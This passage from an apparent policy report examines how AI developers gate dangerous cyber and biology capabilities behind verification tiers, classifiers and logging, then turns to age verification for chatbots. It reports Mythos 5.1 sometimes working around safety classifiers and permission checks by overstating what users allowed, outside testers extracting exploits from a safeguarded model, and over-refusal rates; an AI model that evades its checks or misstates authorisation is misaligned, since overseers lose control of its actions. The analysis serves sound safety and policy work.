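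OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region and will not approve accounts where it is unavailable. If someone fails verification, the system may allow another attempt, but support staff cannot overturn the result or explain the checks behind it. This stops applicants from talking support staff into an exception and keeps attackers from learning how to pass. It also leaves wrongly rejected applicants without a way to identify the mistake. In the American pathogen programme, people who lose access can at least appeal in writing.

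OpenAI's own verification has gone wrong at least once since Blue opened. The company found a technical fault in the process, removed access from the affected individual accounts, and apologised. It asked the owners to apply again under the current rules but did not promise to readmit them. In its explanation, OpenAI did not say how many accounts were affected or what the fault was. Removing access would make most sense if the fault had let people in without a complete check. If so, OpenAI was correcting possible false acceptances by removing everyone affected, including people who had done nothing wrong.

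### Biologists need different evidence

Security testers approved for Anthropic's cybersecurity tiers are still subject to its biological safeguards, and life scientists have to apply through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* names this program as the route to the model's advanced biological capabilities but gives no criteria for admission. OpenAI similarly offers trusted access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research.

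The same four claims apply in biology, but the evidence would differ. A penetration tester gets permission from the target's owner, while a biologist gets it from an employer, a safety committee and, for the most dangerous agents, the state. Companies that sell DNA already ask for some of this evidence when an order looks dangerous, and an AI developer could do the same. It could also ask whether the applicant's institution is certified to hold the pathogen in question.

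Professional standing may be less reassuring in biology than in security testing. Many criminals already have the skill that a security tester's certificate shows, so the certificate mainly helps a developer distinguish honest testers from anonymous users. A trained biologist, however, may have the skill that most would-be attackers lack, so a developer would learn more from evidence of supervision, such as a named project approved by an institution, than from another degree.

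### Vetting the use as well as the user

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* proposes restricting dangerous capabilities to vetted user groups and uses, so that fewer people could try to misuse a model. It treats this as one of several protections, including monitoring and training models to refuse harmful requests.

Anthropic and OpenAI vet applicants more thoroughly than they vet the work applicants plan to do. They check identity and professional standing partly against outside records, but learn about the planned work mostly from the applicant's description. Anthropic's rules for outside customers come closest to DeepMind's second condition, because the company approves each service separately and looks at who can give the model instructions.

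Anthropic said in August that the greatest risk comes from people who can prompt a model directly, because they can try to steer it towards an attack. Someone who can receive only a repair or a security alert has much less room to do so. Anthropic therefore let Enterprise customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security, which returns a description of each flaw and a suggested fix. These customers did not get general access to Mythos.

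When a developer limits what a restricted model can output, the applicant's credentials matter less, so a small business with no security staff can benefit from the model. This approach works for routine jobs with predictable results. A penetration tester needs to try unexpected things, which a fixed product can't easily accommodate, so the developer still has to decide whom to trust for that work. A description of a flaw could also help an attacker if the person running the scan does not own the code.

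### Approvals, rejections and mistakes

Neither Anthropic's programme rules nor OpenAI's Daybreak pages include approval, rejection or error rates. The FBI, by contrast, has disclosed how many people it found ineligible for access to pathogens. Without similar figures, outsiders cannot estimate how many legitimate security workers fail the developers' checks.

An approval rate alone would not show whether a check works. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 100 of them are malicious. A good check that admitted 90% of honest applicants and 20% of malicious ones would approve 89.3% of all applicants, including 20 malicious ones. A worthless check that rejected a tenth of applicants at random would approve 90%, including about 90 malicious ones.

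Developers would therefore have to test for errors. They could hire people to submit false applications and count how many succeed, much as researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested DNA suppliers with disguised orders. They could estimate false rejections by giving a random sample of rejected applications to a second reviewer with time to call employers and clients. Both tests would cost little compared with running the programmes, and a developer could publish the results without revealing which documents its reviewers find most convincing.

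## How approval changes what the model will do

Anthropic and OpenAI attach an approval to an account, check for it when a request arrives and then relax some of the model's safeguards. They also set rules for how approved people log in, and usually keep a record of what those people ask.

### One request from two accounts

Suppose two people each ask Claude to write an exploit for a flaw in their own employer's software. One works on a red team that has Anthropic's Red Team Access, and the other is a programmer whose company never applied for it.

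The tester uses a workspace, a separate area of the company's account, where an administrator has turned on the tier. According to Anthropic, approval has no effect on large organisations' accounts until an administrator does this. In any other workspace, the tester would get the same treatment as the programmer. In this one, the tester can choose Mythos 5.1, while the programmer has to use Fable 5.1, which has the same weights but stricter safeguards.

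Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models explains what happens to the programmer's request. A probe, a small detector that reads the numbers the model computes while processing text, screens all traffic and flags anything related to cybersecurity. Flagged conversations go to a second classifier, itself a language model, and the two results together determine whether the request is blocked. On most interfaces, a blocked request passes to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete these high-risk requests. Opus 4.8 also has its own cyber safeguards, so the programmer may get a weaker answer or none.

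Anthropic relaxes the classifiers to suit the tester's tier, so Mythos 5.1 can write the exploit. No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data or any request with a stated malicious purpose. Both exchanges normally go into a log that Anthropic can check for misuse.

On OpenAI's API, an approved organisation must also invoke its approval in the request. An owner of the organisation's account must first turn on Daybreak for a named project. The organisation's software must then use a key from that project and name the access tier in its request. If a request to GPT-6.1 Terra leaves out the tier, the standard safeguards apply, and the user cannot tell from an ordinary answer whether Daybreak was on. This design keeps a company's other software, such as a customer service chatbot, from getting the permission by accident, but it also gives approved users more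 settings that they could get wrong.

### One model with two sets of classifiers

Anthropic trains its classifiers to sort cybersecurity requests into four categories. Prohibited use includes ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems. High-risk dual use, where approval matters most, includes penetration testing and writing exploits. Low-risk dual use includes scanning public systems, and benign use includes repairing known flaws. Fable's classifiers are meant to block prohibited and high-risk requests. They also block many low-risk requests and some benign ones, because Anthropic's "safety margin" requires a request to look obviously safe.

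The categories are debatable. Anthropic considers it benign to take malicious software apart to see how it works, while OpenAI listed this among the riskier jobs that called for its specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber model. Anthropic also put techniques for evading detection in the prohibited category, though it acknowledged that defenders use them regularly. With Fable 5.1, it let everyone look for flaws in source code but still blocked looking for them in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely to have only the compiled version.

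Using one model for everyone lets Anthropic change a permission without training anything, and offer several tiers at once. But every user's requests then reach a model with the full capability, and only the safeguards limit what it will do. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts on known flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser, compared with 131 for Opus 5. The test left out some of the browser's usual defences. Because of these results, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1, so some honest users' requests are wrongly blocked.

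According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its programming tool Claude Code should see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than under the previous safeguards on Fable 5. Part of the drop comes from allowing searches for flaws in source code rather than from more accurate classifiers. The safeguards still trigger more often than those on Opus 5. In biology, Anthropic reported 85% fewer interventions on harmless elementary and medical questions, but it still sends research questions to Opus models.

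False blocks also cost Anthropic business. Joseph Perla, whose company routes customers' requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

Most of these false blocks probably come from the classifiers rather than the model's own refusals. In Anthropic's tests without the extra safeguards, the model refused none of the harmless requests on sensitive subjects. But it gave unsafe answers to about 5% of harmful requests, under deliberately strict grading, so its training could not replace the classifiers.

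The model's own judgement could not replace the permission check either. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it cannot verify. The older models that Campbell and colleagues tested had the opposite fault, refusing more often when students said they were authorised. In rare cases during internal use, Mythos 5.1 also worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had allowed.

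### A separately trained model

Switching off a classifier does not remove the refusals a model learned in training. OpenAI therefore distinguishes blocks by the surrounding system from refusals by the model, and since GPT-5.4-Cyber it has trained separate models that refuse less. It built GPT-5.6-Cyber by further training its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to find unknown flaws and link exploits into a longer attack, so approved users get a model that is more skilled and refuses less. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

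A separate model keeps the extra training away from the public, because someone who gets past the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol still doesn't have the specialised model. But OpenAI has to train, test and maintain another model, which goes out of date when a better general one appears. OpenAI plans to remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027, less than a year after introducing it.

OpenAI also relaxes safeguards on general models. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but leaves the standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra. Reduced refusals on Astra require Daybreak Red, which also gives organisations access to GPT-5.6-Cyber. If Astra refuses a Blue user's request, the user can switch to Sol or Luna, which may be less capable.

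### Products that return only a patch

Claude Security uses Mythos to scan customers' code, but customers can't prompt Mythos themselves. According to Anthropic, a company's administrator first turns the tool on, and each suggested fix comes with a standard category for the flaw and ratings for severity and confidence.

The user can then make the repair in Claude Code, but only with the models the company already has. A person must approve each patch before it goes in. If someone asked Claude Code at this stage to turn the finding into an exploit, the ordinary safeguards would apply.

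Security companies can build Mythos into their own products in a similar way. They and Anthropic then have to check the output to make sure the model stays within its task. Even without a chat box, customers can influence the model, because they choose the code it reads, and text in that code could contain instructions.

Users also can't ask these products follow-up questions, so a defender who wants to know whether two minor flaws could combine into a serious one still needs direct access to a model.

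### Tying permission to people and machines

An approval protects little if anyone with the password can use it. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have a physical security key, a small device containing a secret that cannot leave it. At login, the key uses the secret to answer a challenge from the genuine website, so a fake login page cannot capture anything reusable. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager does not qualify, because the owner might be able to copy it.

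Strict login rules can also lock out the rightful owner. A user who loses every key can recover the account with a saved recovery code after a 48-hour wait. Support staff cannot bypass this process, and a user who has also lost the codes may lose the account permanently.

Anthropic's conditions for organisations become stricter with each tier. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and an API key is a string of characters that software sends instead of a password.

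| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Multi-factor, and resistant to fake login pages from 15 December 2026 | Multi-factor, resistant to fake login pages | The same, with one company-wide login system |
| API keys in Claude Console | Expire within seven days, with none allowed from 15 December 2026 | Turned off | Turned off |
| Devices | No stated condition | Controlled by the organisation | Centrally managed, with protection against malware |
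| Other conditions | None stated | Company email accounts, outbound network controls, background checks | The same |

A stolen key that expires in a week is less useful than a permanent one, but a week is still long enough for an attack. Anthropic advises customers to move to a system where software receives temporary credentials each time it proves its identity. Anthropic can enforce the rules on keys in its own system, but it relies on the organisation's word about background checks and devices.

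Anthropic also enforces limits of 75 users for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access. Every account administrator counts toward the limit, including those who never test anything. A company with 70 testers and eight other administrators on Red Team Access is three over the limit, and all its workspaces lose access until it removes three people. Administrators can add members of the approved team without a new application, so Anthropic controls the number of users more tightly than their identities.

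OpenAI also limits GPT-6 Cyber to requests from approved network addresses. A thief with valid credentials would have to send requests through the customer's network. This condition suits an office or a data centre better than a tester who travels between clients.

### Logs of confidential work

A developer that judges each request separately can miss an attack spread over many harmless-looking ones. According to TechRadar, Anthropic argued that finding such misuse can require comparing activity across sessions, users and accounts. Such comparisons require stored data, and Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reported that from June 2026 Anthropic kept all traffic to these models for 30 days, even for customers with earlier zero-data-retention agreements. Anthropic said it would not train on the data, would log any staff access and would delete almost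 all of it after that period.

For security testers, such a record is itself dangerous because it may contain a client's passwords, a map of its network and its unfixed flaws. An intruder who got into an AI developer's logs could find ways into many companies. A tester's contract may also forbid sharing this material with anyone, including an AI company's reviewers.

Anthropic's verification programme requires data retention by default. Organisations with an exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the programme without retention, but only for internal work. A penetration testing firm therefore could not rely on the exemption for client work, which is likely to involve its most sensitive data. Amazon's Bedrock service does not support human review of safety flags, so only organisations with an exemption can use the programme there. OpenAI treats Daybreak and data retention as separate settings,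 and approval for one does not change the other.

Both companies have announced ways to monitor use without keeping the data themselves. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that stores the records in cloud infrastructure the customer controls, with a phased release from autumn 2026. By default, the customer also does any human review. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers who store the data pay their cloud provider, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

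OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, looks for patterns across related requests and sends the company a narrow safety signal, but not the prompts or answers, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Customers that want to use GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention must set up this system. OpenAI had not published the technical details when it announced the system in August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, so outsiders could not judge how much the signal would miss.

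Customer-controlled records should work well against a rogue employee or an intruder using a staff account, because an honest employer wants to catch both. They are weaker against a sham company, whose reviewers would be part of the scheme. Developers that give up access to the data have to rely more on automated signals and the original admission check.

### Dangerous knowledge in separate modules

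Existing gates mostly put classifiers around a model that contains the dangerous knowledge. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) proposed building the gate partly into the model. A developer would refuse ambiguous requests by default and let users unlock categories of knowledge by proving their identity or qualifications.

Experts would divide each field into small pieces and ask how often each is used for harmless and harmful purposes. Handling a dangerous pathogen, for instance, involves obtaining, growing and purifying it and operating special equipment, and these steps could fall into different categories. In Wybitul's example for biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, gene-editing protocols require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. He estimates that an identity check would cost less than $2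 per user.

The system also has to recognise which category an answer belongs to. Wybitul considers separate models for different users, which he thinks would be too many to maintain, and external classifiers, which can be weaker than the model they monitor. His new idea is to train the knowledge for each category into its own small module, in four steps:

1. Train an existing model to unlearn the restricted knowledge.
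2. Train a new model to imitate the first one's answers, a process called distillation. Unlearning often hides knowledge without removing it, and a model that learns only from the answers should be less likely to acquire what is hidden.
3. Add a module for each category, and let training examples from that category change only its own module.
4. Train the model to activate a module only when producing content in its category.

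The third step uses gradient routing. A gradient is the calculation of how to adjust each of a model's parameters to reduce its error, and ordinary training applies it throughout the model. For an example x from category k, gradient routing would change only that module's parameters, θ_k:

θ_k ← θ_k − η ∂L(x)/∂θ_k

L(x) is the model's error on the example, and η sets the size of the adjustment. All the other parameters stay the same.

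When a user asks about viral proteins, the model starts to answer and its virology module activates. A program outside the model detects this and looks up the user's credentials in the company's database. If the user has the right certificate, the answer continues; otherwise the program stops it. For uncertain cases, Wybitul suggests extra logging and a safety review before the user sees the answer.

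An attacker could try to avoid the check by keeping the module inactive, but would then lose the knowledge inside it. Anthropic's probe also reads a model's internal activity, but the capability remains in the model when the probe misses something.

Wybitul did not build or test the system, and he calls the module method entirely theoretical. The biggest uncertainty is whether dangerous knowledge can be separated from harmless knowledge. He concedes that some of it may consist of ideas that are each needed for harmless work. Even without the module, a capable model might also work out the missing facts from general biology.

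His one numerical estimate is of how much inconvenience verification would cause. He searched the topics of a million anonymised Claude conversations for biological keywords and found that 0.85% might concern the biology of pathogens. He argues that even a crude rule requiring verification for all of them would burden few people. But the sample covers only free and Pro accounts, and an average over all users doesn't show the burden on particular groups, such as virologists, who might face the check in nearly every conversation.

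Wybitul also argues that asking for verification only where a system now refuses everyone would be a strict improvement. Honest users would gain an option, but safety could suffer because a malicious person with valid credentials would get answers that nobody gets now. He proposes making verification strict enough to deter nearly all such people, so his claim depends on how well the verification works.

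### False blocks, missed attacks and lost access

Both companies acknowledge that approval reduces false blocks but does not end them. A legitimate request may still fail because a setting is wrong, because the request is too ambiguous for a safeguard to allow, or because the model itself refuses. OpenAI invites users to report blocked requests that are clearly defensive, giving the request's identification number and a short redacted description. It also tells them not to send exploit targets or confidential data about third parties, though these details may be what would show the work was legitimate.

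An earlier guide, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, acknowledged that the company would sometimes reject eligible applicants and block approved users' legitimate work. It offered a form for reporting or appealing either mistake.

Missed attacks are harder to count, because a successful one may go unnoticed. Anthropic hired outside testers to look for them in Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws. It never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions it succeeded with help from a second, less capable model. Gray Swan's automated attacker tried 200 harmful or dual-use questions and got useful answers to two, both dual-use.

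These results suggest that the safeguards stop quick and repeatable attacks, though a determined group could spend far more than 74 hours. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results unaided, but it did not report testing this. If they could have, the four successes added little to what an attacker could already do.

Anthropic has proposed rating such failures from 0 to 4, based on how much a technique adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to discover. A technique that adds nothing to existing tools rates 0. For example, getting a model to find the Log4Shell flaw would rate 0 today because every scanner detects it, though it would have been serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw then.

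Approval can also end suddenly. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI removes approval from individuals whose account security falls below its requirements. Even after fixing the problem, they must verify their identity again and reapply, and may be refused. By contrast, a company that exceeds Anthropic's seat limit regains access as soon as it is back within the limit.

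Cutting off a user on suspicion can be justified when the possible harm is severe, but it can also penalize legitimate researchers. Tom's Guide reports in *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* that Anthropic blocked several users in 2026 whose activity resembled work on biological weapons, though the company did not know whether they intended to make any.

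## Setting limits by age

Minors face more limits on AI than most other users. Nearly all of these limits concern what a chatbot will discuss with them rather than dangerous technical skills. One exception is OpenAI's Daybreak programme, which excludes anyone whose individual verification shows they are under 18.

### What the limits cover

Companion chatbots, which play a friend or romantic partner, have some of the strictest limits. In November 2025, Character.AI, a popular companion service, barred under-18s from open-ended chats after several families sued it over harm to their children. Among providers of general-purpose chatbots, Anthropic requires its consumer users to be adults, while OpenAI accepts users as young as 13.

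OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describes a version of the chatbot for teenagers that limits graphic violence, risky viral challenges, content that promotes unhealthy dieting or body shaming, and sexual, romantic or violent role play. Sam Altman wrote in September 2025 that ChatGPT would not discuss suicide or self-harm with teenagers, even for a piece of fiction. Parents who link their account to their child's can manage some settings but cannot read the conversations.

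These rules protect the young user, whereas the Daybreak exclusion mainly protects other people, since a teenager who writes an exploit is unlikely to be its victim. OpenAI states the exclusion only for individual verification and handles organisations separately, so a 17-year-old apprentice might still get access through an employer.

### Checking a document

Users can prove their age by photographing a passport or driving licence. Software looks for signs of forgery and reads the date of birth. The user then takes a live selfie, which the software compares with the photo on the document. The checking company works out the user's age and passes the result to the service, ideally as just a yes or no.

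ChatGPT users who verify their age do so through Persona, which asks for a selfie, an ID or both, depending on the country. According to OpenAI, Persona deletes these images within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. Quick deletion limits how many images a thief could steal.

A genuine ID gives an exact age, so mistakes come from forged or borrowed IDs and from adults who have no ID or won't show it. The *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, gives pass rates for the 32 services it examined. About 73% of users who completed a photo ID check passed as adults, compared with 58% for facial estimation and 40% for credit cards. These figures don't show which method is most accurate, because different people chose each one and their true ages are unknown. Only six services supplied figures on successful appeals,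 so there is little evidence of how often checks wrongly reject adults.

### Estimating age from a face

Facial age estimation needs no document. The user looks into a camera, and a liveness check tests whether the image shows a real person or a photograph. A neural network trained on faces of known ages then estimates the user's age, for example as 22.4, and the service compares the estimate with a threshold.

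The usual measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average gap between estimated and true age. For n people with true ages a and estimated ages e:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |e − a|

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public tests of software that estimates age from faces. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) ran commercial prototypes on about eleven million photographs from visa applications, immigration offices, border crossings and arrests. In results up to August 2025, the average error for people aged 18 to 24 in immigration-office photos ranged from 2.2 years for the best algorithm to 5.9 for the worst. Poor images make the task harder. The newest algorithm from the British company Yoti was off by 2.4 years on police mugshots but by 4.3 on webcam pictures from the border.

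With errors this large, a threshold of 18 would let many minors through. Even an unbiased estimator would judge about half of people just under 18 to be adults. Services can reduce this problem by setting a higher challenge age, such as 25. Anyone who appears to be at least that old passes, and everyone else has to prove their age another way. Shops use the same rule for alcohol. The table gives the share of people at each true age whom three of the algorithms judged to be 25 or older.

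| Algorithm's developer | Age 14 | Age 17 | Age 18 | Age 20 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Idemia (lowest at 17) | 0.1% | 1.9% | 3.0% | 10.2% |
| Yoti | 1.0% | 6.7% | 8.7% | 24.2% |
| Hangzhuo AIlu (highest at 17) | 24.6% | 52.2% | 59.0% | 71.7% |

Idemia's algorithm wrongly passes about 2% of 17-year-olds, but it sends 97% of 18-year-olds to a further check. Raising the challenge age (the estimated age a user must reach to avoid that check) to 28 cuts the share of 17-year-olds who pass to 0.7%, but more adults then have to show a document. Facial estimation therefore works well for people in their thirties but does little for those near the age limit. Ofcom found that four of the five social media services that put adult content behind a facial check had set no challenge age.

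Average error can also hide large differences between groups. *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025) lists an algorithm from Innovatrics as having the lowest mean absolute error overall. In the challenge test, the same algorithm judged 20% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa to be 25 or older, but none of the boys born in Eastern Europe. The samples were small, with a margin of error of about four percentage points on the girls' figure, but the gap is far too wide to be due to chance.

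Developers are still improving the technology. By May 2026, the best result in NIST's test with a challenge age of 25 was an algorithm that wrongly passed 1.7% of minors, give or take one percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. Giving the software an earlier photo of the same person at a known age cut the error of one Idemia algorithm from 3.0 years to 2.0, though a service would have to keep dated photos of its users. None of these tests covers disguises, make-up or attempts to fool the camera, so teenagers may get through more often in practice.

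### Predicting age from behaviour

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans on 20 January 2026, as Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026) reported. The prediction is based on the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT, their patterns of use and the age of the account. If the system predicts that a user may be under 18, ChatGPT turns on its protections for teenagers, even if the user gave an adult's date of birth. OpenAI notifies the user, who can remove the protections by verifying through Persona that they are an adult. OpenAI then stops predicting their age.

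Most users never have to show proof of age under this system. But it relies on account activity, so it has little evidence about new accounts. Built In's *Can ChatGPT Guess Your Age?* points out that a child on a shared device can inherit the previous user's "adult" profile, and the model cannot detect the mistake.

Ofcom has "serious doubts" about how some social media services infer age from behaviour, and suspects that some have missed large numbers of children. It expects services that use this method to protect every user they have not yet determined to be an adult. OpenAI calls its own age predictor "not perfect", but its guide gives no error rates. *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, recommends that external auditors test the predictor.

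Evaluating an age predictor requires two error rates: the share of minors it misses and the share of adults it wrongly flags. On a hypothetical service with 100 million users, 10% of them minors, a predictor that catches 90% of minors and wrongly flags 5% of adults would miss 1 million minors and wrongly flag 4.5 million adults.

| | Restricted | Unrestricted |
|---|---:|---:|
| Minors | 9 million | 1 million |
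| Adults | 4.5 million | 85.5 million |

A third of the 13.5 million restricted users are adults. The predictor makes a mistake with only one adult in twenty, but there are nine adults for every minor. If p is the share of users who are minors, t the share of minors it catches and f the share of adults it wrongly flags, then:

Adult share of restricted users = (1−p)f / [pt + (1−p)f]

On a professional service where minors made up only 1% of users, the same predictor would restrict more than five adults for every minor.

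A stricter predictor would catch more minors but also wrongly restrict more adults. If it caught 95% of minors but wrongly flagged 10% of adults, the service with 100 million users would protect another 500,000 minors and restrict another 4.5 million adults, or nine adults for each extra minor. A quick appeal would let wrongly flagged adults regain access by verifying their age. If 80% of the 4.5 million adults in the original example did so, 900,000 would remain restricted, including people without a suitable document and people unwilling to share one. Appeals would not protect the million minors whom the predictor missed in that example.

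### What happened in Britain and Australia

British law has required pornography sites, and social media services that allow certain harmful content, to use effective age checks since July 2025. The 32 services that Ofcom examined completed more than 69 million checks in the second half of that year, 23 times as many as in the previous six months.

Traffic to pornography sites with new age checks fell sharply. Of 17 sites without checks, ten gained visitors, and one went from nearly 10,000 a day to about 25,000. Some of those who left the checked sites were probably adults unwilling to prove their age. Others may have used a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Awkward checks also drive people away. One pornography provider dropped digital identity services after a week because users gave up partway through.

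Ofcom also tracked the devices of children aged 8 to 14 and found that 8% visited a pornography site in a month. Half of them visited only sites with age checks, and 87% of all visits lasted less than 30 seconds, which suggests that many children were turned away or moved on. Only five children, too few to generalise from, visited pornography sites both before and after the law took effect. Their visits to Pornhub, which had added checks, fell from 122 to 8, but one of them, a 14-year-old boy who had previously visited only Pornhub, went on to try 25 different sites.

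The checks have had less visible effect on social media. In Ofcom's surveys, the share of children aged 11 to 17 who recalled seeing harmful content in the previous four weeks was 70% before the rules began and 73% afterwards. Age checks only partly explain that result, because a service that has identified a user as 13 still has to find the harmful content and stop recommending it.

Survey estimates vary on how many children bypass age checks. PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks* reports that 5% of children said they had bypassed an age gate and 16% thought they could. A quarter of those aged 11 to 17 had used a VPN in the previous six months, but Ofcom found that only 5% had used one to reach content or features meant for older people. Particle.news' *UK Survey Shows Kids Bypassing Age Checks Under Online Safety Act* reports that 32% of children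 in a survey by the charity Internet Matters had bypassed a check. The questions and age groups differed, and children may not admit to breaking a rule.

Children mostly used simple methods to get past age checks, such as giving false birth dates, borrowing logins and IDs, and, as Biometric Update reported, drawing on their faces to look older. In the Internet Matters survey, 26% of parents said they had allowed a child to bypass a check, and better facial estimation cannot stop a parent from sitting in front of the camera for the child.

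Australia has barred under-16s from holding accounts on major social media platforms since 10 December 2025. The government announced in January 2026 that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. But many children had several accounts, and the figure does not measure how many opened new ones with a false age.

AI companies should expect similar movement between chatbots. A teenager restricted by one chatbot can try another, and the chatbot with the fewest age checks may also have the weakest safeguards.

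### From Ginsberg to Paxton

American law on age limits grew out of the problem of judging books by their effect on the most vulnerable readers. In *Butler v. Michigan* (1957), the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not stop adults from buying a book because it might harm children. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Court confirmed that states could restrict sales to children. Sam Ginsberg, who ran a luncheonette on Long Island, had sold magazines with nude pictures to a 16-year-old boy. The Court upheld his conviction even though adults could lawfully buy the same magazines, because a state may define obscenity more broadly for minors.

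Websites can't judge a customer's age by sight, as shopkeepers usually can, so the Supreme Court worried for years that online age limits would burden adults. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), it struck down a federal ban on sending indecent material to minors. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), it kept a narrower law blocked, partly because filtering software on home computers might protect children while restricting adults less.

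In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld, by six votes to three, a Texas law requiring websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their content was sexual material harmful to minors. The majority held that adults have no constitutional right to reach such material without proving their age, so the burden on them was only incidental. It therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must advance an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The dissenters wanted strict scrutiny, which would have required Texas to show that no less restrictive law would work.

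The ruling gives states good grounds to require age checks for sexually explicit chatbots. It offers less support for age limits on chatbots that provide companionship or technical instruction, because its reasoning depends on material that is already obscene for minors. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and refused to create a new category of speech that states could keep from children. Exploit code differs from a violent game, and courts have not settled how far a chatbot's answers count as protected speech. These constitutional limits apply only to governments, so OpenAI can exclude minors from Daybreak without a law requiring it.

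### New laws for chatbots

California's SB 243 has applied to companion chatbots since 1 January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images and suggestions. People harmed by a violation can sue. SB 243 does not require age verification, so an operator that never learns a user's age may have fewer duties than one that does.

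Another California law, AB 1043, narrows that gap. As signed in October 2025, it applies from 1 January 2027 and requires operating systems to ask for the user's age when someone sets up a device. The system then tells each app which of four age groups the user belongs to: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. The law treats an app developer that receives this signal as knowing the user's age range. It doesn't require a document or face scan. This protects privacy, but it means the system relies on an honest answer, usually from a parent.

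The federal GUARD Act would be much stricter. As introduced in the Senate in October 2025, the bill would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot providers to verify every user's age using more than a stated birth date, even for adults who only want help with a spreadsheet.

Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of the companion app Replika €5 million in 2025, partly for having no age verification. Since March 2026, Australian industry codes have required companion chatbots to keep minors away from sexual and self-harm content. The British government announced in June 2026 that it would bar under-16s from certain social media services. It expects the rules to start in spring 2027 and has asked Ofcom to study how services can tell 15-year-olds from 16-year-olds, few of whom have a driving licence or a credit card.

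### Age as a condition for hazardous help

The best argument for keeping hacking tools from teenagers is that they are, on average, more impulsive than adults. Psychologists have found that by around 16, people reason roughly as well as adults when they are calm, but that self-control under excitement or pressure from friends keeps developing for several more years. A teenager might understand why breaking into a school's network is wrong and still do it on a dare.

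Minors are also harder to hold to account. In many places they can cancel contracts they have signed, and courts usually punish them less severely. Terms of use and the threat of prosecution therefore give a developer less control over a 16-year-old than over an employed adult.

Supporters of age limits can point to firearms and driving. US federal law forbids licensed dealers to sell handguns to anyone under 21, or rifles and shotguns to anyone under 18. American drivers aged 16 to 19 have nearly three times as many fatal crashes per mile as older drivers, so clear evidence supports an age limit for driving. No comparable figures exist for teenagers using AI security tools. Driving laws also combine age limits with lessons, tests and supervised practice, and many states let minors shoot under an adult's supervision.

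Some teenagers commit serious computer crimes. Britain's National Crime Agency reported that the average age of suspects in its cybercrime investigations was 17 in 2015. In 2023 a London jury found that two teenagers had taken part in attacks by Lapsus$, a group that broke into large technology companies. But police may catch young offenders more easily than professional criminals or foreign intelligence officers, so suspects' ages are a poor guide to who does the most damage.

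The most capable attackers are mostly adults, and an age check lets them through. If minors would cause 5% of the harm that restricting access could prevent, an age rule that stopped 90% of them would prevent only 4.5% of that harm. A group that includes both minors and adults could also have an adult apply for access.

The benefit is probably even smaller for Daybreak. OpenAI already verifies individual applicants' identities, and a teenager planning an attack is unlikely to apply under their real name. The age rule therefore mostly affects minors willing to identify themselves, who are the easiest for a developer to trace and ban.

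Many of these teenagers have good reasons to want the tools. American school teams learn to defend computers in a national competition called CyberPatriot. Santiago Lopez, an Argentine who started hunting for software flaws at about 16, was 19 when he became the first person to earn $1 million in rewards through HackerOne, which pays people to report such flaws. Excluding someone like him until 18 delays training that defenders need. The harm is limited because minors can still practise on deliberately vulnerable systems and ask ordinary models for help, though those models refuse more security requests.

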